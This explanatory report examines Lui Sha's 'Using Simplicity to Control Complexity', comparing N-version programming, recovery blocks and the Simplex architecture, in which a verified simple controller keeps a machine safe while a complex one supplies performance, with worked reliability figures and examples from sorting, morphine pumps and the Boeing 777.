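# Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and the argument for verified simple cores

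## What problem was Sha's essay trying to solve?

In the essay *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (IEEE Software, 2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha asked how engineers can build a dependable system when much of its software is too complicated to get entirely right. He proposed that one small component, simple enough to verify, should guarantee the few properties that must never fail, while a complex component supplies the performance. Many engineers instead favoured writing the same software several times in different ways. According to Foo's slides on the essay, Sha found that this diversity can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture, and that having a simple, reliable core matters more than the amount of diversity.

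### Why engineers cannot check everything

Software does not wear out, so when a program fails in service, the cause is usually a mistake someone made while specifying, writing or changing it. Engineers have two main ways to find such mistakes before release. They can test the program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected, or they can use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the program meets its specification for every permitted input.

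Testing software and proving it correct both get harder as the number of possible situations grows, and that number grows very fast. If a program's behaviour depends on 20 independent yes-or-no conditions, there are about a million combinations, and a computer can try them all. With 60 conditions there are about 10^18, and at a million tests per second trying them all would take more than 36,000 years. Real control software also depends on continuous measurements, timing and what happened earlier. Testers therefore try only a sample of cases, which tends to reveal common faults and miss rare ones. A proof avoids running every case, but it still has to cover every way the parts can interact, and somebody first has to write down exactly what "correct" means.

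Different methods of checking software also find different faults. Tröger's university lecture course *Software Dependability* (2014) describes a 1991 experiment by Timothy Shimeall and Nancy Leveson in which students looked for faults in a set of combat-simulation programs, using methods that included code reading, data-flow analysis and testing. Most of the faults that one technique found were missed by all the others. A program that has passed one kind of check may therefore still contain many faults that another would have found.

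The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University with US defence funding, notes in *A Technical History of the SEI* (2016) that a project often writes less than 15 percent of its system's code afresh. Much of the inherited code has defects, some known and some not. The designers of a practical system therefore have to make something safe out of components that vary in quality and price.

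Since nobody can promise zero faults, engineers work with probabilities. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois teaching slides based on Sha's own, defines a system's reliability, R(t), as the probability that it works as specified, without a failure, for at least a time t. If an aircraft's control software has R(10 hours) = 0.999, it will fail on about one ten-hour flight in a thousand. This definition requires a specification, and Randell, Lee and Treleaven pointed out in *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (1978) that without an authoritative one, nobody can say anything about a system's reliability. Sha's essay gives a formula for R(t) in which complexity lowers reliability and development effort raises it.

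### Recovering from errors

If some faults will always remain, the system has to keep working despite them. Randell and colleagues distinguished three terms that people often use interchangeably. A fault is the cause, such as a bug in a program. An error is the resulting incorrect part of the system's internal state, such as a wrong balance in a bank's database. A failure occurs when the system's behaviour departs from its specification, for instance when the bank sends out a wrong statement. The bug and the wrong balance have to be corrected separately. Randell and colleagues observed that most systems must recover from their errors to keep going, whereas repairing the underlying fault is very desirable but can often wait.

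The two standard ways to recover from an error are backward recovery, which returns the system to an earlier good state, and forward recovery, which moves it to a new, safe state. *An Introduction to Software Engineering and Fault Tolerance* (2010) also calls them rollback and rollforward. Restoring last night's copy of a damaged file is backward recovery. Steering out of a skid is forward recovery, because the driver can't return the car to where it was before the skid. Tröger recommends backward recovery when nobody can predict how far an error has spread, though it usually takes time, and forward recovery in control loops, where the spread is predictable and a late answer may do more harm than a slightly wrong one.

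Sha proposes a forward recovery approach in the abstract. Most software designers considered forward recovery too difficult, but Foo lists familiar cases that Sha used to support it. Ethernet, the common standard for local computer networks, occasionally lets messages collide and corrects the collisions, because that is easier than preventing them. TCP, the internet's transmission protocol, handles congestion the same way. Sha also included democracy, arguing that a mechanism for removing bad leaders works better than relying on infallible ones.

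By 2001 engineers had two well-known schemes for tolerating software faults, both of which need more than one version of the program. James Horning and colleagues introduced the first, the recovery block, in 1974. The system saves its state at a checkpoint, runs the primary version and applies an acceptance test, which checks whether the output is fit to use. If the output fails, the system restores the checkpoint and runs an alternate version. It repeats this until an output passes, or reports a failure if no alternates remain. This is backward recovery, and it depends heavily on the acceptance test, which has to be simple enough to be free of design faults itself. Tröger cites a naval command and control system from 1985 in which recovery blocks covered over 70% of failures, but added 60% to the cost of implementing the software and 40% to its running time.

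N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen developed in 1977, replaces the acceptance test with a comparison. Two or more teams independently write programs from the same specification, wherever possible using different algorithms and programming languages. The programs run in parallel and exchange results at agreed points, and a decision mechanism, typically a majority vote, picks the output. The system continues with that output, so it has nothing to roll back. The method depends on independent teams only rarely making identical mistakes, which Avizienis called a "fundamental conjecture". Airbus used the method in the flight computers of the A310 and A320, and the Software Engineering Institute describes it as the dominant approach to software fault tolerance before Sha's.

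### Two camps and one budget

The University of Illinois slides present the choice as a dispute between two camps. The "diversity camp" argues that a mixture of programs should resist bugs, just as a field with a mixture of crops resists disease, and that nobody should put all their eggs in one basket. The "bullet-proof your basket camp" would spend everything on a single version and do it right the first time. The labels come from the slides, but the choice runs through the essay. Tröger summarizes it as whether to spend the money on several diverse versions or on one ultra-robust version.

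Both camps have a point. A second team may well avoid a mistake that the first team made, and a single team with three times the money will leave fewer mistakes. The two approaches conflict because budgets are finite. If a manager orders three versions for the price of one, each team can put in only a third of the effort, and each of the three voting versions is worse than the single version the same budget could have bought.

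Sha kept the idea of a second component but dropped the requirement that it do the same job as the first, which put him in neither camp. The slides illustrate this with power steering. The powered system makes the wheel easy to turn, and if the power is lost, a mechanical backup lets the driver keep steering with more effort. Because the backup does less, it is much easier to make reliable.

### Critical properties and logical complexity

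The steering example relies on a distinction between critical and desirable properties. Critical properties must always hold: the driver can steer, the aircraft stays controllable, and a sorting program's output is in order. Desirable properties, such as easy steering, economical flight and fast sorting, are worth having, but safety does not depend on them. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, distinguishes minimal required features from desirable ones.

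Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi had already drawn this distinction in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), where they divided the requirements on a controlled machine into safety and performance specifications. A safety specification rules out "mishap states", in which the machine causes damage or injury. A performance specification sets targets such as how quickly the machine responds and how closely it follows commands. They also explained why the two can conflict. A controller that reacts strongly to every deviation responds fast, but if it reacts too strongly, the machine becomes unstable. An engineer with one controller therefore has to compromise between speed and stability, while an engineer with two can tune one of them for stability alone.

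Sha also distinguished between two kinds of complexity. Programmers usually mean computational complexity, the number of steps a program needs to finish its work. Sha was interested in logical complexity, the number of steps someone needs to verify that the program is correct, which depends on how many cases or states they have to check. A program can be high in one and low in the other. Bubble sort is slow but easy to verify, while faster sorting methods are usually harder to get right.

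Residual complexity is the part of this checking that remains to be done. In a footnote to a 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains that a program may start with high logical complexity but has zero residual complexity once someone has formally verified it and others can use it as it stands. A "simple" program therefore does not have to be short. Sha's example is the backup controller of the Boeing 777, whose control laws derive from those of the older 747. He counts it as simple because engineers had used and understood those laws for over 25 years. He describes its residual complexity as low rather than zero, which seems right, since a long service record is good evidence but not a proof. Even a formally verified program needs checking again if someone alters it or uses it for a job outside its specification.

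### The patient and the autopilot

In the abstract of the essay, Sha starts from the "widely held belief that diversity in software constructions entails robustness" and asks whether it is true. The abstract does not mention components that nobody can verify, which are the starting point of the 2008 paper. There Sha states that many practical systems cannot avoid components whose correctness is "either impossible or impractical to verify", and gives two examples. According to Foo's summary, the essay had already made the point that engineers can exploit complex software without verifying it, provided that simple software guarantees the critical requirements.

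One example is a patient recovering from major surgery who presses a button on a pump to get more morphine, or a similar painkiller, when the pain is bad. Too much can kill, and the Software Engineering Institute records that early generations of these pumps had fatal accidents. The patient is, in effect, the complex component. No one can prove that a person in pain will press the button sensibly, yet the pump as a whole must be certifiably safe. The institute suggests a simple limit on the amount of morphine over a given period, adjusted for the patient's weight. The patient controls the dose within that limit, which is the purpose of the device, since only the patient knows how much it hurts. If the patient requests more than the limit allows, the pump stops the morphine and alerts the nurses.

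The other example comes from aviation, where the standard DO-178B grades software by how critical it is. The autopilot in Sha's example is certified to Level A, the highest grade. The flight guidance system, which directs the autopilot, is so complex that its makers can get it certified only to Level C. The autopilot therefore takes commands from a less trustworthy component, yet the flight control system as a whole must still meet Level A. Engineers have to design the autopilot to stay safe whatever commands it receives, because it needs the guidance system and so cannot be isolated from it.

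Sha calls the patient impossible to verify and the guidance system impractical to verify "under current technologies". Better proof tools could one day make it practical to verify a guidance system, and the case for a separate safeguard would then rest on cost. Those tools would not help with the pump, because the patient would still be impossible to verify.

### Upgrades on a running system

Sha had come to the subject through a practical problem, the fear of changing software that works. At the Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, he and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple safe one so that operators could replace control software while the plant kept running. In the 1995 report, Sha and colleagues described a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality and shown that it worked on a pilot plant.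 The production line never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, the last attempt to modify them had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want another attempt. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1996), in *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, added that change can also be forced, because systems built from commercial parts have to take upgrades, bugs included, when the vendors issue them.

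The usual protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and take the majority's output. Copies share every design mistake, so this protects only against hardware failures. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If the operators upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

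Their solution was analytic redundancy, in which two components may produce different outputs as long as both satisfy the same stated requirements. The report's example is the oxygen mask on an airliner, which is less comfortable than a pressurised cabin but also delivers enough oxygen to keep passengers alive. To demonstrate the idea, the group had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. According to the report, these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Later prototypes included a diving controller for the US Navy and a simulator study of F-16 manoeuvres. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process for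 making semiconductors.

A new upgrade is the clearest example of software that nobody has reason to trust yet. In the 2001 essay, Sha extended the remedy to complex software in general, including software that has passed its tests but still has hidden faults. He compared it with N-version programming and the recovery block, assuming the same total effort for each.

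## Why not write several versions and let them vote?

To compare one version with several, Sha needed to estimate how much a given amount of work improves reliability. He based the estimate on three observations about software projects, which the University of Illinois slides call postulates. The first is that a more complex program is harder to make reliable, other things being equal. The second is that programmers find the obvious bugs quickly but the last few only with great effort, if at all. The third is that every budget is finite.

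Sha expressed the first two postulates in a formula for reliability:

R = exp(−kCt/E)

C is the program's logical complexity, E is the effort spent on it, t is how long the program has to run, and k is a scaling constant. The failure rate is kC/E, so doubling the complexity doubles it and doubling the effort halves it. Returns on effort diminish, in line with the second postulate. If a second year of work halves the failure rate, halving it again takes two more years.

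Let x be kCt/E, where E is the whole budget. When x is small, it is roughly the probability that a single version built with all the money will fail during its mission.

### One good version or three cheaper ones

The slides include an exercise about a component that has a mean time to failure of ten years and must run for one year. A single version survives the year with probability e^(−0.1), or 0.905. If three teams share the same budget, each version gets a third of the effort and fails three times as often, so its reliability r is e^(−0.3), or 0.741. A two-out-of-three vote gives the right answer when at least two versions are right, which has probability 3r² − 2r³, or 0.833. The three versions together are therefore less reliable than the single version.

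The slides leave the answers to the students. The reliabilities here were calculated for this report from Sha's formula and do not come from his essay.

| x | One version, whole budget | Three versions voting, a third of the budget each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.833 |
| 0.045 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | 0.9990 | 0.99997 |

Below about x = 0.045, voting is more reliable than a single version. The single version fails with probability of about x. The voting system fails only if at least two versions fail together. There are three possible pairs, and each fails with probability of about (3x)², which gives 27x² in total. When x is small, x² is so much smaller than x that 27x² is still less than x. At x = 0.001, the single version fails about 37 times as often as the voting system.

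All of this assumes that the versions fail independently. According to leepike's *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, Sha's answer was that one version is almost always better, even if faults in different versions are uncorrelated. The formula supports this only for software that fails on more than about 4% of its missions, and safety-critical software has to fail far less often. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) mentions a requirement of at most one failure in 10,000 demands for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. At that level a finite budget is no argument against voting, so if voting is still a poor choice, it must be because the versions fail together.

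### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first large test of this. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

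Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, but programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

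About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can go wrong when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since the ones Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both.

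Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered their objections one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics thought the students had worked too casually. Knight and Leveson replied that the students' programs failed on average only 7 times in 10,000 runs, a lower rate than in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. The critics called 200 tests inadequate, but those tests were only an entry check after the students had done their own testing. The critics also said that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson had deliberately kept it short by leaving out all advice on how to solve the problem. The critics' 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which made the programs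 more alike.

The critics' best evidence was their own experiment, in which they found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical, and that the critics had not measured such shared failures. A NASA group that included one of the critics measured them in 20 programs written for a different task, and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

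Bishop (1995) makes a stronger objection in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. The launch decision combines many conditions with "or", so a wrong value for one condition has no effect unless all the others are false. The inputs that make the others false are the same for every program, so even unrelated faults tend to show up together. Bishop's analysis suggests that this could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred, and the excess in the experiment was about tenfold. Much of the effect may therefore come from the choice of problem. The NASA task left little room for this kind of masking, but its programs still failed together, largely because several programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem in the same way.

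### How much is a vote worth when failures overlap?

Littlewood and colleagues explain why some overlap is almost inevitable, using a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, that each program has a 10% chance of getting a hard input wrong, and that no program gets the others wrong. One program then fails on one input in 1,000. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on one in a million. Instead, both fail on one in 10,000, because when the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too. In general, the probability that both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

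This means failure rates can't simply be multiplied together, but the second program in the example still makes the pair ten times better than either program alone. A manager can also require the teams to use different methods, in the hope that problems that are hard for one team will be easy for the other. In principle, such a pair could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Bishop describes pairs of faults in a nuclear protection program that never caused a joint failure, because one fault in each pair always produced a wrong 1 and the other a wrong 0.

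Under Sha's formula, a version that gets the whole budget fails a third as often as a version that gets a third of it. Splitting the budget among three versions and letting them vote is therefore worth the money only if the voting system fails less than a third as often as one of those versions alone.

Two experiments from 2026 add evidence from programs written by AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. Of the agents' 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently, mainly because many of them computed the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman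 and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models, mostly small or older ones, on 224 programming problems. Voting among three solutions raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43% of the gain that independent failures would have brought.

| Programs | Source for the figures | Reduction in failures from three-version voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 by students, 1986 | Knight and Leveson | about 17 times |
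| 20 for NASA | Bishop | 4 times |
| 12 for flight control, 1993 | Bishop | about 13 times |
| 48 by AI coding agents | Ron and colleagues | 3 times |
| Solutions from twelve language models | Nogueira and colleagues | 1.2 times |

By this test, voting was worth the extra effort in the first three experiments, made no real difference in the fourth and was not worth it in the fifth. The 1986 experiment favored voting, even though people often cite it against N-version programming. Its three-version systems failed about 40 times in a million runs, compared with the one failure expected if the versions had failed independently. That was still much better than the threefold improvement the formula predicts for a single version with triple the effort. The NASA figure is less certain, since the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a roughly thirtyfold reduction for the same programs.

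Results varied widely around these averages. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the three-version systems from 1986 were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, and much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting did little to reduce failures from the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times in a million and a group of three failed 419 times.

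Cheap AI-written code also weakens the third postulate. Shape of Code notes that cost was always a major obstacle to N-version programming. If the second and third versions cost almost nothing, developers don't have to divide a budget among the versions, and even a small improvement from voting may be worth having.

Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Testing involves a similar trade-off. Running versions against each other is a good way to find bugs, and it found 31 of 33 faults in one project that Bishop describes. But Popov and Littlewood (2004) warn in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* that this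 kind of testing can improve the individual versions while making them less diverse.

Airliner flight controls must have a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot confirm that versions fail independently at such low rates. The formula favours voting most at these rates, provided that the failures are independent.

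### What a simpler alternate adds

A recovery block doesn't need a majority of its versions to be correct. If its acceptance test always recognises a wrong output, the system fails only when every version fails. Sha's proposal also makes the alternate simpler than the primary. The following figures are for x = 0.1, with a perfect test, independent failures and the budget divided equally between the versions.

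| Arrangement | Reliability |
| --- | --- |
| One complex version | 0.905 |
| Three complex versions, voting | 0.833 |
| Three complex versions, perfect test | 0.983 |
| Two complex versions, perfect test | 0.967 |
| One complex version and one ten times simpler, perfect test | 0.996 |

Replacing the vote with a perfect test raises the reliability of the three versions from 0.833 to 0.983, because one correct version is now enough. With two complex versions and a test, the probability of failure is 3.3%, compared with 9.5% for the single version. Making the alternate version ten times simpler cuts it to 0.36%. The test and the spare version account for about two thirds of the total reduction in percentage points, but simplifying the alternate gives the larger relative reduction, about ninefold compared with threefold.

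Nobody has a perfect test, so the benefit depends on how many errors the test catches. If it catches 90% of the complex version's wrong outputs and never rejects a right one, the arrangement with the simple alternate reaches 0.979. If it catches only half of the wrong outputs, the arrangement reaches 0.908, hardly better than putting all the effort into one complex version.

Simplicity also limits the damage from overlapping failures, which matters more than the extra decimal places. In the worst case, two equally complex versions fail on exactly the same missions, and the system is no more reliable than a single version built with half the effort, at 0.819. If the simple alternate would fail on only 2% of missions, then at most 2% of missions can end in a joint failure, even if its faults overlap with those of the complex version. With a perfect test, the system's reliability is therefore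 at least 0.980. Proving the alternate correct rules out joint failures, so there is no need to assume that the versions fail independently.

The simple program alone would reach a reliability of 0.990 if it received the whole budget. Most of the reliability therefore comes from the simple program, and the reason to keep the complex one is its performance.

The naval command system that Tröger describes gives a rough check against practice. According to Sha's formula, spending 60% more on a single version would have removed only 37.5% of its failures, whereas the recovery blocks covered over 70% for the same extra cost.

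### How far can anyone trust the formula?

Popov and Strigini observe in *Reliability of Diverse Systems* that the two sides cannot settle their argument rationally until they agree on how to estimate the benefit of diversity in a given case. Sha's formula is one such estimate, but he chose it to fit his postulates rather than deriving it from data.

There is good evidence for the second postulate. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing such a fault takes a lot of work and improves the program very little. They also calculate that engineers need about 46,000 hours of failure-free testing to be 99% confident that a system's mean time to failure is at least 10,000 hours, and ten times as much testing for a mean time ten times longer. Sha's formula has the same proportion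 between effort and failure rate, but the testing calculation concerns the effort of demonstrating reliability, which may differ from the effort of achieving it.

The three postulates fit many other formulas equally well. If the failure rate falls with the square root of effort, so that halving the rate takes four times the work, splitting the budget does less harm, and voting wins whenever x is below about 0.16, which includes the slides' example. If the failure rate falls with the square of effort, voting wins only when x is below about 0.004. In 1997 Hatton used a different model to compare one very good version with several ordinary ones. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) reports that Hatton favoured several, especially because engineers are not able to make a really good version.

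Complexity is even harder to measure. C is a number in the formula, but the postulates don't define a unit for it, so "ten times simpler" is an assumption that can't be checked by counting lines of code. The formula also implies that no finite amount of effort can make a program fault-free unless its complexity is zero. Yet six of the 27 programs written by students and 27 of the 48 written by AI each passed a million tests without a failure.

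Sha's argument for a simple alternate depends much less on the exact formula than his argument against voting does. It requires only that the simpler program fails less often than the complex one, and that a reliable mechanism detects when the complex one has gone wrong.

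## How can a simple component guarantee safety while a complex one is in charge?

Sorting is the easiest example because a computer can check that a list is in order much faster than it can sort one. Sha imagines that engineers have proved a bubble sort program correct but cannot verify a faster program, ComplexFastSort. Bubble sort repeatedly goes through a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order.

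### Sorting with a program nobody trusts

Sha puts ComplexFastSort and the bubble sort in separate virtual machines, which are walled-off parts of a computer, so that a fault in one can't damage the other. ComplexFastSort has access to the list only through a small verified object called "permute", which lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. When ComplexFastSort finishes, the permute object checks in one pass that the list is in order. A timer, based on ComplexFastSort's expected speed, limits the wait. If the list passes the check in time, it becomes the output. Otherwise the bubble sort takes over.

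| What ComplexFastSort does | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Sorts the list correctly and in time | The list passes the check and becomes the output |
| Leaves items out of order | The check fails and the bubble sort takes over |
| Tries to drop, add or change an item | The permute object blocks it |
| Runs forever or crashes | The timer expires and the bubble sort takes over |
| Tries to overwrite the bubble sort | The separate virtual machine blocks it |

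A correct output contains exactly the original items, in order. The permute object keeps the items the same, and the check ensures that any list the system accepts is in order. If the system rejects the list, the bubble sort still receives all the original items, so its output is correct too. This guarantee doesn't depend on how ComplexFastSort works, and Sha points out that even a human could do its job.

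Sha classifies this design as a recovery block. An ordinary recovery block has to restore a checkpoint before it runs the alternate, but this one doesn't, because the alternate can sort a scrambled list as well as the original.

A failure slows the system down. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, a good fast sort about 20 million and a bubble sort up to 500 billion. At 100 million comparisons a second, the check takes about a hundredth of a second, the fast sort about a fifth of a second and the bubble sort up to 83 minutes. The system therefore guarantees a minimum speed as well as a correct answer, though the minimum is very low. Sha notes that engineers can raise the minimum by replacing the bubble sort with a faster verified program.

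Slides from a University of Illinois course turn the example into an exam question. Joe can write a bubble sort reliably, but has a 50% chance of getting the faster quicksort right. A program earns an A if it is correct and fast, a B if it is correct but slow, and an F if it is incorrect. With quicksort alone, Joe has an even chance of an A or an F. If he adds a check and a bubble sort to fall back on, he has an even chance of an A or a B.

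On his blog, Lee Pike describes a version from the 2001 essay in which the bubble sort does the checking, since it can go through an already ordered list quickly. He objects that this would miss lost or altered items. If a faulty quicksort turned 5, 2, 9 into 2, 9 or 1, 2, 3, the result would pass because it is in order. Comparing the lists' lengths would catch the missing item but not the altered ones. Pike also suggests sorting the input with both programs and comparing the results, but that means waiting for the slow one. The permute object in Sha's 2008 design solves the problem with less computation, because it gives the fast sort no way to lose or alter an item.

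The result can still be wrong if the specification that engineers used in their proofs is wrong. For example, if the specification gives the wrong alphabetical order for accented letters, the system will consistently sort them in that order.

### From checking outputs to checking states

Control commands can rarely be checked so easily. If a flight computer commands the elevators to move by two degrees, there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct, and the aircraft can't undo the movement. Sha's solution checks the state that the command would lead to. If the command might make the system unstable, the decision module rejects it. Otherwise, as Sha puts it, "we give it the benefit of doubt". A poor command may then waste fuel or make the flight uncomfortable, but the simple controller can still recover from it.

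A system can be safe now but already past the point where the simple controller could keep it safe. Crenshaw gives the example of a car three metres from a wall and driving towards it at three metres per second. It hasn't hit anything, but it will in a second, and it may already be too late to brake. The decision module therefore needs to know the recovery region, which *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) defines as a set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on.

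The Simplex architecture repeats a cycle many times a second. Sensors measure the machine's state, and each controller computes a command. The decision module predicts where the complex controller's command would take the machine by the next cycle. If the predicted state is inside the recovery region, the module sends that command to the motors. Otherwise, it sends the simple controller's command.

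Suppose the machine starts inside the recovery region. Each command that the decision module accepts from the complex controller keeps the machine inside that region. When the decision module rejects a command, the simple controller takes over from a state it can handle. The machine therefore stays safe whatever the complex controller does, just as the list comes out sorted whatever ComplexFastSort does.

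### A dot and a wall

Crenshaw illustrates the rule with a dot that moves along a line towards a wall 50 metres away. The dot should get as close to the wall as it can, as quickly as possible, without hitting it. The complex controller always commands full speed (1 metre per second), and the simple controller always commands a stop. The dot needs 3.5 metres to stop from full speed.

The decision module decides once per second. In that time the dot can travel 1 metre at full speed, and it needs another 3.5 metres to brake, so the simple controller has to take over once fewer than 4.5 metres remain. At 45 metres, the dot has 5 metres left and would have 4 after another second, so the complex controller stays in charge. At 46 metres, it would have only 3 left after another second, so the simple controller takes over and stops it at 49.5 metres.

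The dot stops half a metre short because the decision module can intervene only once a second. With ten decisions a second, the threshold would be 3.6 metres instead of 4.5. Speed affects the threshold more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the dot could move at 2 metres per second with the same brakes, it would need 14 metres to stop, and the threshold would be 16 metres.

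Crenshaw assumes that the dot's position is known exactly, but for a remote-controlled car on a walled track, she allows an error of 0.25 metres in the estimated position. The simple controller must keep the car at least 0.5 metres from the wall, and the complex controller at least 0.75 metres.

### Finding the recovery region

For the dot, the recovery region is a simple matter of braking distance. An aircraft or a balancing machine has several quantities that change together, so engineers often describe the region with a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov:

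V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ 1

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the state, measured from the point of balance, and P is a table of constants that sets how much each number and each combination of numbers counts toward V. V is zero at the point of balance and positive everywhere else. Engineers choose P so that V keeps falling while the simple controller is in charge, much as a marble loses energy as it settles at the bottom of a bowl. If V starts at or below 1, it therefore stays there. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and the engineers make sure it lies entirely within the safety limits.

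Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, give values of P for a simplified model of an aircraft. If a is the angle at which the wing meets the air and q is the rate at which the nose is rising, both measured from balanced flight, their values give approximately

V = 0.14a² + 0.13aq + 0.08q²

With a = 2 and q = 2, V is 1.40, which is outside the region. With a = 2 and q = −2, V is only 0.36. The angle is the same in both cases, but the nose is still rising in the first and already coming back down in the second. A separate limit on each quantity would treat the two cases alike.

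According to Abdi and colleagues, engineers can calculate P and the simple controller's settings together, given the safety limits and how hard the motors can push. The calculation uses a linear approximation of the machine, which is accurate only near the point of balance. For an inverted pendulum, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the rod within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of vertical.

An ellipsoid may leave out many states from which the machine could still recover, so the decision module may overrule the complex controller earlier than necessary. Wang and colleagues propose designing several simple controllers, each with its own ellipsoid, and letting the complex controller run while the machine's state is inside at least one of the ellipsoids. Abdi and colleagues describe another method, in which the decision module calculates what could happen if the complex controller acted for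 one more interval and the simple controller then took over. The module rejects the complex controller's command if any of the possible states are unsafe.

Sha's group used the same principle in the pendulum it let audience members reprogram, a rod mounted on a moving cart. Crenshaw describes an outer region of states from which the rod could still be saved, and a smaller region inside it where the complex controller was allowed to act. The space between them gave the simple controller room to take over.

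### Is the Boeing 777 an example?

Sha calls the Boeing 777's flight control system a "fine example" of his principle. He says the complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary controller, derived from the 747, can handle.

Bartley's *Boeing B-777* (2001), written from inside Boeing, supports only part of this. The aircraft does have a Normal mode with all the features and a Secondary mode with fewer. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* adds that Secondary mode uses "simplified" computations, has no autopilot and makes the elevator and rudder more sensitive at some speeds. That fits the idea of a simple component that gives up performance.

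But the reason for switching is different. According to Bartley, the computers enter Secondary mode when failures prevent them from supporting Normal mode, for instance when they lose all airspeed data. Neither source mentions a switch when the aircraft nears the edge of a recovery region, or says that the secondary laws came from the 747. Bartley compares the 777 with the 747-400 only on flight deck controls.

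The same flight computers also run both modes, so Secondary mode can't help if all of them fail. For that case, the 777 has a third mode, Direct, in which separate, mainly analogue electronics pass the pilot's commands straight to the actuators that move the control surfaces. Direct mode is therefore better protected from the complex software than Secondary mode is.

Sha's pump won't deliver too much morphine even if the patient requests it. The 777 only makes the controls harder to move when the pilot approaches a limit, so a pilot who pushes hard enough can still exceed it. Boeing evidently trusted the pilot's judgement over the computer's in an emergency, while in Simplex the decision module always has final control. The 777 is a good example of a simple backup, but these sources don't show that it uses Sha's decision rule.

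### What the guarantee depends on

Sha lists three conditions that engineers have to verify for a given fault model (the faults they expect the system to survive).

- Protection: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple core or the software that connects the two.
- Timeliness: the simple core always runs in time.
- Fault tolerance: the simple core works correctly despite every fault in the fault model.

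In the sorting example, the virtual machines provide protection and the timer keeps a stalled program from blocking the bubble sort. But if the verified bubble sort takes 83 minutes, it can't meet a ten-minute deadline.

Early Simplex systems often did not fully meet the first two conditions. Mohan, Bak and colleagues explain in *S3A* (2012) that both controllers and the decision module ran as ordinary programs on the same operating system. If the operating system crashed, the simple core could stop too, however carefully engineers had verified it.

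System-Level Simplex isolates the simple controller and the decision module by running them on separate hardware, such as a chip with configurable circuits, while the complex controller stays on the main processor. Abdi Taghi Abad (2019) points out in *Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* that using another core of the same processor is usually not enough, because a fault in one core may disrupt every core's power or clock settings. Full isolation can therefore require two separate boards, which adds to the cost.

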